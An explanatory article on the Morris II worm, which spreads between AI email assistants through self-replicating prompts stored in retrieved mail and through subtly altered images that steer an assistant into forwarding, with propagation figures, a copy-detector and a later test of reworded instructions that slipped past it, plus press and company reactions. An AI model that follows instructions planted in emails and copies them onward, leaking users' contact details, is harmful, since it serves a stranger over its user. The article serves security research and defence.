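# The reception of the Morris II AI worm: press coverage, company responses and the debate over its realism

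## What Morris II did in the laboratory

Morris II is a computer worm that spreads between AI email assistants, programs in which a language model reads a person's mail and writes replies. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built it and made it public in March 2024 in *Here Comes The AI Worm*. To keep it from escaping, they ran it only on virtual machines on their own laptops, against an assistant they had written.

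Cohen was a doctoral student at the Technion in Haifa who had come to Cornell Tech in New York on a summer program, and Bitton worked for the software company Intuit. Nassi was a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell Tech. He joined the faculty of Tel Aviv University in 2025, according to the biography for his talk *From prompt injection to Promptware* (2025). The name Morris II comes from the Cornell connection, because Robert Tappan Morris was a graduate student at Cornell University when he released what became known as the Morris worm on November 2, 1988. One guess at the time was that it disrupted a tenth of the computers on the internet. Morris became the first person tried and convicted under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986.

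A worm is malware that copies itself from one host to the next. Unlike a virus, it does not need to attach to another program. Morris II's hosts are email assistants whose stored mail contains the worm's text. The worm travels as the text of an email or, in one version, as an attached picture, and no program code passes between hosts.

### The text version

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text in a prompt. When an assistant passes an email to its model, the model can therefore treat a sentence in the email as an instruction. This is called prompt injection, or indirect prompt injection when the sentence arrives in outside content such as an email or a web page.

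The assistants that Morris II attacks also store old emails. Before answering a message, the assistant searches this store for the most similar emails and adds them to the prompt, so that the reply fits the user's earlier correspondence. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and the number of emails retrieved each time is the context size, k.

Suppose an attacker emails Alice, whose assistant answers her mail automatically. The assistant replies and stores the exchange, which makes it a host. Later, Bob writes to Alice about another matter. Her assistant retrieves the k stored emails most similar to Bob's and adds them to the prompt. If the attacker's email is among them, the model follows its instructions. It copies email addresses and phone numbers from the other messages in the prompt into the reply to Bob, along with the attacker's text. Bob's assistant stores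 the reply and becomes the next host. Cohen and colleagues call this kind of spread passive, because the worm can't spread from Alice's assistant until someone writes to her.

The attacker's email opened with a harmless request for a meeting. The rest did three jobs. A role-play passage served as a jailbreak, that is, it got the model to set aside its usual rules; a second instruction told the model to repeat the whole passage in its answer; a third told it to append the personal data. The authors call such a text an adversarial self-replicating prompt and define it by its effect on a model G:

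G(w ‖ x ‖ y) → payload ‖ x

Here x is the prompt, w and y are the surrounding text, ‖ joins pieces of text, and the payload is the harmful output, in this case the personal data. Because the model's reply also contains x, the next model to read it receives the same instruction. The prompt makes the model produce another instruction instead of the data an ordinary prompt would yield. Cohen and colleagues compare this with older attacks such as SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a form as if it were a command.

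They also class Morris II as a zero-click worm because no user has to open an attachment or follow a link. However, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the application must still store, retrieve and process the attacker's email automatically.

### The first measurements

For the March 2024 test, the authors took 50 emails from one author's academic account, the last 25 he had received and the last 25 he had sent. They connected their assistant to two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro. They used each received email in turn as the new message, while the store held the other 49 emails and the worm. They repeated this at ten context sizes, from 5 to 50, for a total of 250 queries.

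They checked whether the search had retrieved the worm's email, and whether the reply contained both the attacker's prompt and some personal data. A copy of the prompt counted only if it was identical to the original, although a slightly altered copy might work just as well. For the data they were more lenient, and a single correct address or phone number was enough. Multiplying the two rates gives the propagation rate, the share of incoming emails whose automatic reply carries the worm onward. Gemini Pro produced these results:

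| Emails in context (k) | Worm's email retrieved | Prompt and data in the reply | Authors' estimate of spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% | once in 10–20 incoming emails |
| 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | once in 2–5 |
| 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | about once in 10 |

The two rates moved in opposite directions as the context grew, so the worm did best with a medium-sized context. With a small context, the worm's email was rarely included, because it had to be among the few stored messages most similar to the incoming one. Larger contexts nearly always included it, and k = 50 always did because the assistant retrieved the entire store. But Gemini carried out the attacker's instructions less often when more mail surrounded them. The position of the worm's email in the context made no difference at k = 10 but a large difference at 30 and 50. The stolen data also became less accurate.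 Gemini invented no email addresses up to k = 15, but at 35 and above, between 10% and 50% of the addresses in its replies appeared nowhere in the mail it had read.

These rates rest on few cases. At each context size, one incoming email accounts for four percentage points, so a retrieval rate of 5–10% means one or two emails. The estimate of one infection in every two emails is also on the high side, because it requires the top retrieval rate and the top replication rate to occur at the same k (60% of 80% is 48%), whereas retrieval tended to rise with k and replication to fall.

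The GPT-4 results, which the paper lists under ChatGPT, are harder to use because some of them conflict. For k of 5 to 10 they match Gemini's, with perfect replication and 5–10% retrieval. The paper reports that 30–50% of replies contained prompt and data for k of 15 to 50, but it also gives 0–30% for k of 35 to 50, which is part of the same range. The retrieval and replication figures for k of 35 to 50 are also the same as Gemini's, which suggests a mistake in the write-up. The paper does show two differences between the models. Up to k = 30 GPT-4 invented no addresses, whereas Gemini invented some (under 20%) once k reached 20, though the paper's figures for GPT-4's invented addresses conflict for larger contexts. GPT-4, unlike Gemini, was also not affected by the position of the worm's email in the context.

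### The image version

The second version attacks assistants that let a model's answer decide what the program does next, and it needs no stored mail. The authors wrote a client that asked a model whether to reply to each incoming email, forward it or treat it as spam, and then acted on the answer. An attacker who controls the answer can therefore choose what the program does next, which the authors call steering the application's flow.

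The researchers used a real Cyber Monday advertisement from the drone maker DJI. The model classed the original email as spam, and the client filed it away. The researchers then made changes to the attached picture, too small to notice, until the model responded to the email with "forward". The client now forwarded the advertisement, with the altered picture, to other people, whose assistants would then process the picture. Infection and spread happen in one step, without waiting for another message. The program's ordinary forwarding function sends the picture on, so the model does not have to copy out a long text as it does in the other version.

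Cohen and colleagues needed white-box access to work out those alterations, meaning a copy of the model itself and not just the ability to send it questions. They used LLaVA-7B, a small open model that reads both pictures and text. They defend the assumption that an attacker would have this access by arguing that few models are in use, that anyone can download many of them, and that some closed ones have leaked. They add that a picture made for one model might work on another, but they did not test this.

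The client also asked LLaVA who might be interested in the message, giving it eight recent emails from an author's account. LLaVA could take in so little text that the researchers had to cut each email to its first 256 tokens, or word fragments. Over 80 runs, it picked the correspondents in the first three positions less than 34% of the time and those in the last five more than 50% of the time. The researchers did not measure a propagation rate because they reasoned that a forwarded message has by definition spread. They also tested how much text a picture can make the model produce, using ten photographs of biological worms and passages of up to 64 tokens, and found that success fell as the passage grew longer. The image version therefore shows that a picture can trigger an automatic action in one model whose inner workings the attacker can access.

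### Limits and countermeasures in the first paper

Cohen and colleagues admit two main limits. In the text version, the prompt and the stolen data are visible in the reply, so a person who has to approve each message may notice them and stop the worm. The researchers nonetheless call it bad practice to make users compensate for a weakness in the system, and note that fully automatic assistants have no one to approve messages. The second limit is that very few networks of such assistants existed at the beginning of 2024. The researchers expected more to appear, and forecast worms in real products, perhaps within two to three years.

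Because the worm depends on copying, the researchers suggest that the assistant or the model's provider rephrase every output so that no piece of the input survives in working form. Defenses against jailbreaks and monitoring the traffic between assistants for patterns that worms leave would also help. The simplest measure against the text version is to stop adding new mail to the store, but the assistant then loses its knowledge of recent correspondence, which the store was meant to provide. The researchers reported the work to OpenAI and Google before publication and stated that the worm exploits no bug in either company's models.

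### From one mailbox to chains of assistants

In September 2024, *Unleashing Worms and Extracting Data* described both the worm and a different attack on RAG systems, in which a user questions a chatbot repeatedly to extract the documents behind its answers. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi report extracting between 80% and 99.8% of the 1,000 patient-doctor conversations stored in a medical chatbot they built. They got these figures under favorable settings, with 800 queries and 20 documents in the context each time. The share fell to 43.4% with five documents, and was 42.9% with the older model Gemini 1.0 Pro.

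That paper's review of six defenses is more useful for understanding the worm. Cohen and colleagues rate only one, storing only content from trusted people, as able to prevent the worm outright. Limiting the number of queries does nothing against it. Human approval, limits on message length, automatic filters and a minimum similarity for retrieval make the attack harder but don't rule it out. The effective defense is again the one that makes the assistant less useful, because an assistant that stores only its user's own emails is missing half of every conversation.

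The January 2025 revision of *Here Comes The AI Worm* dropped the image version and tested the text version on 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, the energy company whose internal mail became public after its collapse, instead of on a single mailbox. In the March 2024 version, the assistant answered mail by itself. In the revision, a user asks the assistant to write a new email, expand a short draft or answer a message, and then sends the result. Cohen and colleagues name Microsoft Copilot and Gemini for Google Workspace as products that work this way and have the properties the worm needs, but they still ran the experiments on their own software. The worm's text therefore appears in front of a person at every step, which weakens the title's "zero-click" claim more than Cohen and colleagues acknowledge.

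The researchers tested each of the three uses 1,000 times with Gemini 1.5 Flash. At a context size of 20, about one in five emails carried the worm onward when the assistant was answering a message or expanding a draft. The rate was lower for emails written from a subject line alone, because the search retrieved the worm less often. The worm in these tests opened with a paragraph about Enron, so the one-in-five rate applies to a message that the attacker has tailored to the target organization. When the assistant fetched 70% of its store, it retrieved the Enron version 77.1% of the time and a version with a general note of congratulation 19.5% of the time.

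A worm must also survive repeated copying, and the revision's definition requires the prompt to pass through a series of models intact. The researchers tested this by passing the worm along chains of 20 employees, feeding each assistant's output to the next. More than 90% of outputs still contained both the prompt and the payload up to the eleventh step. By the twentieth, the figure had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on the context size. At a context size of 10, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed near 100% throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped to 64%. The researchers placed the worm's email in the context each time, so the results measure only copying and don't account for the chance that the search fails to retrieve the email.

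The revision also clarifies what an attacker gains. The prompt affects what the model writes but not where the email goes, so the stolen data reaches other users rather than the attacker. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the aim as embarrassing people or spreading spam and propaganda. Many of the email addresses the model listed were also wrong (26% with 10 emails in the context and 37% with 100), often because it had made up a plausible address from a person's name.

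### The Virtual Donkey

The January 2025 revision added a detector, the Virtual Donkey, named after a weapon in the video game *Worms*. The worm must copy itself to spread, so a reply that repeats a long stretch of an email in the context may be a sign of the worm. The detector scores the overlap between the reply and each of those emails with three standard measures of text similarity (BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR), and a simple statistical classifier uses the highest scores to decide whether to flag the reply. The detector is fast and cheap because it makes no further call to a language model.

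On Enron emails with the original worm it caught every case (a true-positive rate of 1.0) and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of harmless replies (a false-positive rate of 0.015), or about one in 66. The authors describe it as robust against worms unlike those in its training data. Their own results support this only in part:

| Test material | Worms caught, standard setting | False alarms, standard setting | False alarms when set to catch every worm |
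|---|---|---|---|
| Original worm, Enron mail | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Payload: cowboy persona | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Payload: phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| Payload: shopping spam | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| Unfamiliar jailbreaks | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Hillary Clinton's emails | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

At its standard setting, the detector performs well on new payloads and jailbreaks, but less well on another person's email. Cohen and colleagues call it essential to catch every worm, since a single miss lets the chain continue. On most of the unfamiliar material, catching them all would mean flagging between half and nearly nine tenths of ordinary replies, as the last column shows. The researchers did not test the detector against attackers who know how it works, so they present it as an obstacle rather than a full defense.

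Cohen, Bitton and Nassi published the peer-reviewed version, *Here Comes the AI Worm*, at the 2025 ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS). It calls the worm RAGworm and the detector DonkeyRail. The paper reports that each compromised client infects 20 new ones within one to three days, depending on how many emails its user sends. At the rate in the January revision, one email in five, 20 infections would take about 100 emails, each to a different person who also uses a vulnerable assistant. That is a lot of email, about 33 a day over three days or 100 in a single day. DonkeyRail again catches every worm in the main test, with 1.7% false alarms and a delay of at most 38.3 milliseconds. The accompanying code also goes beyond the researchers' own software with a demonstration on Gemini Workspace.

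DonkeyRail did worse in an outside test. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) passed messages along chains of three email agents. One stored message contained a harmless extra instruction to add seven to a ticket number and pass the procedure on. Xiao tried 72 wordings of this instruction and counted a wording as working if the second and third agents both did the sum on new numbers. With the model GPT-6 Luna, 19 wordings worked. DonkeyRail missed 8 of them and flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies. With GPT-6.1 Sol, no wording spread, but the detector flagged 98 of 192 legitimate replies.

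Nearly all the false alarms occurred when the user had asked the assistant to quote a message or reuse a template, and none came from ordinary acknowledgments, so the rate in daily use would depend on how often people make such requests. The misses are more serious, because the authors trained their detector on a worm that copies itself word for word, and a reworded instruction can still work on the next assistant. When Xiao adjusted the threshold to reduce false alarms, DonkeyRail caught one of the 19.

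## How the press and the AI companies responded

The technology magazine Wired was the first to report on Morris II. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi had shared their paper and website exclusively with the magazine, according to Slashdot's *Researchers Create AI Worms That Can Spread From One System to Another*, which carried long extracts from Wired's article on March 3, 2024. On March 4, the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduced the paper's abstract in *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, a post on his blog Schneier on Security, and the British newspaper The Independent ran its own story.

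Cohen and colleagues posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv on March 5, after this first round of coverage. Reporters already had the text from the project's website, where it was titled *ComPromptMized*. The preprint's title, *Here Comes The AI Worm*, closely resembles Wired's headline, "Here Come the AI Worms". Trade sites kept writing about the worm that week. On March 28, an American group that supports the Technion, Cohen's university, published a profile of him.

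### What the coverage got right and wrong

Most outlets described the test setting correctly. Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* (2024) said the demonstration took place in a laboratory. Rigby, in *Here Come the AI Worms*, a short summary of the Wired article, noted that the researchers had not attacked a publicly available email assistant and that nobody had yet seen such a worm in the wild. Even PC Gamer's *An AI worm has been developed to burrow its way into generative*, which joked about an "ouroboros-like nightmare", said clearly that the attack had run only on test systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Self-Propagating Worm Created to Target Generative AI Systems* followed the paper most closely. It correctly listed the kinds of data stolen, explained the role of jailbreaking and reported the proposed countermeasures.

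The Independent's story, *AI worm that infects computers and reads emails created by researchers* (Cuthbertson, 2024), reported demonstrations against email assistants without mentioning that the researchers had written the assistants themselves. Its headline is also misleading, because the worm never runs as a program on anyone's computer.

The most serious factual error was in TechRadar's *Researchers create AI "worms" able to spread between systems*, which reported that the worm had stolen social security numbers and credit card details in the researchers' tests. Cohen and colleagues wrote the worm's prompt to request email addresses, phone numbers and other addresses, and they scored the replies on email addresses and phone numbers. TechRadar's claim probably comes from Nassi's remark in the Wired article that the stolen data "can be" names, telephone numbers, credit card numbers, social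 security numbers or anything else confidential. He was describing what an attacker might find in a mailbox.

Elgan made a similar mistake in *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*, an article for IBM. He listed card and social security numbers among the things the worm can extract, and then wrote that the researchers had demonstrated "these capabilities", but they had not tested whether it could extract those numbers. The claim about capability is still reasonable, because a model that copies out a phone number would probably copy out a card number too.

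Moonlock's *Zero-click worm can exploit ChatGPT, Gemini, and other AI tools* (2024) stated that the worm does not use jailbreaking, although the text version of the worm depends on it. The abstract of the Morris II paper probably caused the confusion. It lists four risks that earlier research had covered (dialog poisoning, membership inference, prompt leaking and jailbreaking), then turns to the question of whether attackers could go further and build malware. Moonlock listed the same four, in the same order, as things the worm does not do. The article also recommends defenses against jailbreaking as a way to stop the worm from copying itself.

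Some smaller errors made the worm sound either more or less dangerous than the paper did:

- IT Brew's *Worm fans* explained "zero-click" by saying that the program runs if somebody opens the email. In fact, nobody has to open it.
- American Technion Society's *A New Cyberattack Is Worming Its Way In* (2024) counted LLaVA among the three most popular AI tools. The paper describes it as an open model that academics commonly use.
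- Moonlock wrote that the paper "assures" readers that worm attacks will emerge within two to three years. The researchers had written "maybe".
- PC Perspective's *Meet The First Generative AI Worm* told readers that the attacks were unlikely to work against current commercial products. The researchers had deliberately avoided testing any, for fear of releasing the worm, so their results gave no grounds for reassurance.

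The researchers sent their queries to the GPT-4 model through OpenAI's programming interface, from software they had written, and never attacked the ChatGPT chatbot or any other finished OpenAI product. Many reports nevertheless said that Morris II had broken the protections of ChatGPT, which most readers know as a chatbot. The researchers' own wording also contributed to this misunderstanding, because the paper uses the name "ChatGPT 4.0".

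### What OpenAI and Google said

Before publication, Cohen and colleagues sent the paper to both companies through their bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. On January 30, 2024, Google classified the findings as intended behavior. After the researchers and Google exchanged a series of emails, the company's AI red team, which attacks Google's own AI systems to find weaknesses, asked for a meeting to "get into more detail to assess impact/mitigation ideas on Gemini". The paper does not date this request or say whether the meeting took place. Google declined to comment when Wired asked about the research.

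Google's two reactions are compatible. The bounty program had to decide whether the report described a flaw in a Google product, while the red team could be interested in the technique even if the report described no such flaw.

The paper records no reply from OpenAI, which responded publicly in a statement to Wired. A spokesperson said the researchers seemed to have exploited "prompt-injection type vulnerabilities" through user input that nobody had checked or filtered. The company said it was working to make its systems "more resilient". It also urged developers to protect their applications against malicious input, according to Computing's *Experimental Morris II worm can exploit popular AI services to steal data*.

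OpenAI thus accepted part of the task of defending against such attacks and left part of it to the developers who build on its models. In the text version of Morris II, the unchecked input was the attacker's stored email, which either the assistant or OpenAI could have filtered. OpenAI's reported statement did not name a specific change or give a date for one.

Some later articles described this general promise as a repair already under way. Elgan wrote that OpenAI had "acknowledged the vulnerability" and was working on resistance to this kind of attack. Moonlock wrote in a heading that both companies "are working on solutions", but for Google it reported only the emails and the request for a meeting. It left out the January 30 decision. Raconteur, a British business magazine, made the broadest claim, reporting that the researchers had alerted the developers of all three models, who were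 working to patch the flaws. The paper mentions reports only to OpenAI and Google. It gives no indication that anyone contacted the developers of LLaVA, who were researchers at two American universities and Microsoft.

The word "patch" also implies a defect in the models, which the researchers had denied. They wrote on their website that the worm was not OpenAI's or Google's responsibility because it exploits "bad architecture design for the GenAI ecosystem". Silicon Republic's *New worm can propagate through generative AI, researchers warn* (2024) quoted the passage on March 4. In their view, the fault lies with whoever connects a model to a mailbox in a way that lets a stranger's text control what the assistant sends.

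The researchers prompted the model in their test assistant to "read and remember" the stored emails, without warning it that the emails might contain instructions from outsiders.

The model's provider could carry out two of the researchers' countermeasures, rephrasing outputs and blocking jailbreaks, so the researchers did not leave everything to application developers. Slashdot readers disagreed about who was to blame. One wrote that any first-year programming student learns to filter input and that OpenAI's and Google's developers apparently had not. Another blamed the "contrived email assistant", which added incoming mail to a prompt and then acted on the answer without any controls.

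### Why a bug bounty program can call this intended behavior

Google has not published its reasons for the January 30 decision, but the rules of its program suggest some. A few months earlier, Google (2023) had issued criteria for reports about its AI products. It accepted reports of prompt injections that the victim cannot see and that change the victim's account or belongings, and of injections into tools whose decisions directly affect users. It excluded jailbreaks in a person's own session and issues it already knew about. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which contain the same criteria, require a report to show that a flaw in the design or implementation of a Google product could cause serious harm.

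Morris II resembles the attacks that Google accepted, since a hidden instruction makes an assistant send out its user's data. But the assistant belonged to the researchers, and Google supplied only the model. Gemini Pro repeated a passage and listed some addresses because its prompt contained instructions to do so, and language models normally follow such instructions. The researchers would have had a much stronger case under the same rules if the same email had made an assistant in Gmail leak a user's contacts. Indirect prompt injection was also a known problem by January 2024, which may have counted against the report.

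Google's *Frequently asked questions* give three reasons for closing a report without a fix: the product works as intended, the impact is small enough to accept, or the company had already found the problem. Such a rejection therefore does not mean that Google considers the attack harmless. The abuse rules add that risks of misuse are often inherent in a useful feature, which may need safeguards rather than removal. For example, an email assistant has to read mail from strangers to answer it.

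OpenAI's program had a similar limit. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* reported that when the program opened in 2023, its terms excluded problems with the content of prompts and responses unless they also verifiably affected the security of an OpenAI service. OpenAI explained that safety problems in a model are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. A bounty program works best when an engineer can find the faulty line of code, correct it and check that the attack no longer works, but no single faulty line makes a model follow instructions in an email.

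Developers who build assistants on these models therefore can't rely on the provider to remove the weakness. The provider can make its model harder to jailbreak, but it receives the prompt as the application assembled it and may not be able to tell which sentences came from the user and which from a stranger. The developer does know, and also decides whose mail the assistant stores and whether it can send a reply without approval. Google and OpenAI have the same duties when they sell their own assistants.

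### No public record of a fix

No public record shows that OpenAI or Google changed a model or product because of Morris II. The lack of a record is weak evidence that neither did, because their bounty programs would be unlikely to reveal such a change. Google lets researchers publish a report on its bounty site only if it is marked "Fixed", which excludes reports closed as intended behavior. OpenAI's 2023 terms forbade researchers from disclosing the vulnerabilities they submitted. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, told TechTarget that this ban was "shortsighted" because the public should know about risks that a company chooses not to fix.

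In the January 2025 revision of their paper, Cohen and colleagues still got the worm to spread with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a newer Google model than the one they had first reported on. Google had not by then stopped its models from copying the worm when an unprotected assistant passed it to them. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) repeated the attack on Falcon3, an open model from December 2024, and found that the attack still worked. The weakness was therefore not limited to the original models, but Falcon3 is neither OpenAI's nor Google's, so the result can't show whether either company fixed anything. Neither experiment tested the filters that a company might have added to a finished email product.

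Both companies have since changed what their bounty programs accept. Google opened a separate program for AI products on October 6, 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported base rewards of up to $20,000 for attacks that alter a victim's account or data in a major product, and up to $15,000 for those that extract sensitive data. The announcement excluded prompt injections and jailbreaks, but only as complaints about what a model writes. The program covers data theft and unauthorized actions caused by indirect prompt injection in Google's products, according to *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, a poster by Google staff members Kotheimer and Di Bartolo for the 2026 DEF CON hacking conference.

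OpenAI (2026) took a similar step on March 25, 2026, with a new safety bounty. It accepts cases in which an attacker's text takes over a victim's agent, such as ChatGPT Agent, and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. It still excludes ordinary jailbreaks. The announcement doesn't mention Morris II, and the original experiment would not clearly qualify, because it attacked the researchers' own software. OpenAI also requires the behavior to be reproducible at least half the time. A worm that spreads in one email out of five, as in the January 2025 tests, would not meet that requirement if OpenAI counted every email, including those for which the assistant never retrieves the worm.

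## Whether the experiment showed a realistic threat

The security experts interviewed by journalists in 2024 mostly accepted that Morris II had spread between the researchers' AI assistants. They disagreed about how new the idea was and whether anything similar would happen outside a laboratory.

### An old flaw in a new place

Bruce Schneier called the worm "a natural extension of prompt injection" on Schneier on Security, but added that it was "neat to see it actually working". Earlier research supports the first point. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), an early paper on indirect prompt injection, described an email with instructions for a digital assistant to write to all of the user's contacts and include the same instructions. A chat application running on GPT-4 followed them and prepared messages to three addresses. The mailbox was a mock-up, and the researchers supplied the email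 and the contacts to the model.

Cohen and colleagues cite that paper as an initial discussion of malware for such applications, and describe their own worm as the first example. The idea of an email that makes an assistant pass it on was already at least a year old. Their main additions were the store of old mail, where the prompt can remain until a later message arrives, and measurements of how often the attack works.

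Andrew Bolster, a research manager at the software company Synopsys, was less impressed than Schneier. He told Dark Reading that such attacks were "no different in threat than the use of SQL injection", an old technique for passing commands to a database as ordinary text, though it was tempting to see them as existential threats. He said this kind of attack stems from an overlap between data and program instructions that is as old as computers.

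In his May 2024 essay *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier compared the same flaw to one in the American telephone network of the 1960s. AT&T sent its control signals down the same line as callers' voices, so anyone who played a 2,600 Hz tone into a pay phone, even with a toy whistle from a cereal box, could call for free. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but the problem remained until the company moved the control signals to a separate channel in the 1980s. Schneier saw no way yet to do the same for a language model, because people want the text it reads to change what it does. Developers can block each attack once they know about it, he wrote, but the possible variations are endless.

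SQL injection, by contrast, proved fixable, which weakens Bolster's comparison. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explained the difference in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. A programmer can send a database its commands and its data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, so it has no such boundary to enforce. David C therefore thinks that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection. He also points out that SQL injection became rare only after a decade of break-ins and leaks, when developers adopted safer habits. Hackers had known of it since the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010. He fears a similar wave if companies build language models into most of their applications without planning for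 prompt injection.

The two attacks also differ in the damage they can do. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Schneier and Nassi, argues that an SQL injection usually affects only the database, whereas an injected prompt can use any permission the application has. For an email assistant, that includes reading private mail and sending replies. The paper concludes that the SQL analogy understates the threat. Nassi had used the analogy himself in the Morris II paper, but there he was describing the cause of the attack, which is similar.

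Bolster was right that Morris II was no existential threat, since its payloads sent spam and leaked contact details. But the flaw it exploited is still serious, because it resembles SQL injection and has no equivalent fix.

Both men suggest limiting what the system can do. Bolster would split it into smaller parts with checkpoints between them, so that an operator can notice when an email agent starts producing odd output. David C favors a rule that a model should have only a stranger's privileges while it processes that stranger's text. The rule came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", and Baibhav Bista. It would have prevented Morris II's assistant from putting the attacker's email and the user's private correspondence into the same prompt, but the assistant would also have lost much of the benefit of searching old mail.

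### Who would release one

Max Heinemeyer, chief product officer of the security company Darktrace, doubted that criminals would want an AI worm. He told Raconteur that generative AI was still too erratic for them to rely on, and that anyone who released such a worm would have every law enforcement agency in the world after them, as happened after the WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017. He thought a state was more likely to build one, and said that some states might already have done so in secret. But he thought even a state could use it only once, because defenders would then develop protection against it.

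Etay Maor, chief security strategist at Cato Networks, had some direct evidence from his staff, who read criminal forums. They had found criminals using language models mainly to write phishing emails in languages they didn't know. Some groups wanted to recruit machine-learning specialists and talked of building their own models, but most forum members were about four years away from having anything very useful. Maor had not yet seen malware that spreads and runs without supervision. He said criminals were "trying to get there" but choosing easier methods first.

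James McQuiggan, who promotes security awareness for KnowBe4, took the opposite view. He told IT Brew that if researchers have a proof of concept, "the cybercriminals are already doing it". He gave no example, and Maor's team had been looking for this kind of activity.

Heinemeyer's point about reliability matters less for a worm than for a targeted attack. If a prompt fails to copy itself into one reply, the attacker loses nothing and can succeed with the next incoming email. Making a profit is harder, because the stolen data does not reach the attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the worm lacks a general channel for sending secrets back. An attacker who wanted the data would need to add one.

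People have often released worms for reasons other than money, however. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, reviews 17 major worms from 1999 to 2017. It focuses on conventional worms that destroy data and does not directly address worms made of prompts, but it does show who released worms in the past. Only about a quarter of the 17 were clearly meant to make money. Individual hackers were probably behind most of the email worms before 2005, and some of them seem to have wanted to cause havoc or show off their skill. ILOVEYOU, which infected about 50 million systems in 2000, took an estimated two weeks of one person's work.

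Organized criminals have been more cautious, as Heinemeyer would expect. The Conficker worm of 2008 spread so far and attracted so much attention that the group behind it never used it for a major attack. WannaCry, which investigators attribute to North Korea, brought in about $250,000, far less than the $81 million that North Korea stole from Bangladesh's central bank in a targeted attack.

Halstead and Righetti also asked 4 security experts and 13 experienced forecasters how likely it was that at least one attacker of each type would release a data-destroying worm within a year, if able to. The median expert's answer was 90% for hobbyists, 60% for teams of ten experienced hackers and 35% for the largest state teams. The forecasters gave 99%, 90% and 5%. Halstead and Righetti's own estimate for the teams of ten was 4%. The estimates for organized groups therefore differ widely, but all three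 for hobbyists are high.

In the Raconteur article, Heinemeyer and Maor discussed criminals and states but not hobbyists. A worm like Morris II could suit a hobbyist well because it is written in plain English and does not need a rare software flaw to spread without user action. Halstead and Righetti find that discovering such a flaw is the hardest part of building a modern conventional worm.

Hobbyists lost their hold on email once before, when filters improved. By 2004, a filter Microsoft had introduced the year before was catching more than 90% of unwanted mail. A filter could also block Morris II once someone had reported it, because its copies are meant to be identical. In that sense Heinemeyer is right that an attacker can use such a worm only once. But blocking one worm would leave the method available to the next attacker, and David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases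 because an attacker can reword a prompt in endless ways.

Nassi told Raconteur it was too soon to judge the threat from attacks that use generative AI, and that "we'll find out in a few years, based on how the industry reacts". In the same article, Jason Nurse, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Kent, advised reviewing AI systems for security risks, as with any other technology, before relying on them.

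### Software that answers without asking

The researchers attacked assistants they had written themselves, which answered mail without human approval. *AgentWorm* (2026), a later study of self-spreading attacks, dismisses such settings as "toy sandboxes". It also objects that earlier attacks like Morris II spread only one hop and stop when the assistant retrieves different material.

The setting was artificial, though the researchers chose it to avoid releasing the worm. The objection about a single hop is only partly right. The worm survived many steps in the chain tests of January 2025, although those tests bypassed retrieval. In normal use, a worm that the assistant fails to retrieve lies dormant in the store, and a later email may still cause the assistant to retrieve it. How long it stays dormant depends on what mail arrives.

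Automatic replies are the more important issue, because a user who reads each draft before sending it could stop the text version. Security Boulevard's *Self-Replicating AI Malware is Here*, a digest of early reactions, included advice that requiring human approval is "a crucial mitigation". Cohen and colleagues replied that people should not serve as a patch and that some systems run without approval, but neither point shows that approval would fail where it exists.

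A better argument for their position is that people tend to stop checking an assistant's work. In the comments under Schneier's May essay, a reader wrote that people trust human assistants but verify their work. Schneier answered that people may also trust an assistant enough to be "comfortable not verifying everything". He added that people have thousands of years of experience with human mistakes and very little with mistakes by AI assistants. Someone who approves dozens of good drafts a day may well approve a bad one too. Even so, a long role-play passage and a list of phone numbers would look strange in a reply about a meeting. The image version would be harder to catch, because the user would see only an ordinary advertisement.

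As evidence that automatic systems exist, Cohen and colleagues cite applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that choose their next action from a model's output. They don't count these applications or say how many handle email. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* fairly describes the experiment as establishing "feasibility, not an uncontrolled worm observed on public email systems".

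### How adoption changes the numbers

A worm also needs enough vulnerable assistants to spread to. The following example is only an illustration, with invented figures for mail volume and adoption. Suppose an infected assistant receives 40 emails a day and answers them all automatically. At a propagation rate of 5–10%, which is at the low end of the laboratory results, two to four of its replies carry the worm. Each reply goes to the person who wrote the incoming email, and creates a new host only if that person also runs a vulnerable assistant:

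new hosts per day = incoming emails × propagation rate × share of senders with a vulnerable assistant

| Senders with a vulnerable assistant | New hosts per day | Time per new host |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02–0.04 | 25–50 days |
| 10% | 0.2–0.4 | 2.5–5 days |
| 100% | 2–4 | 6–12 hours |

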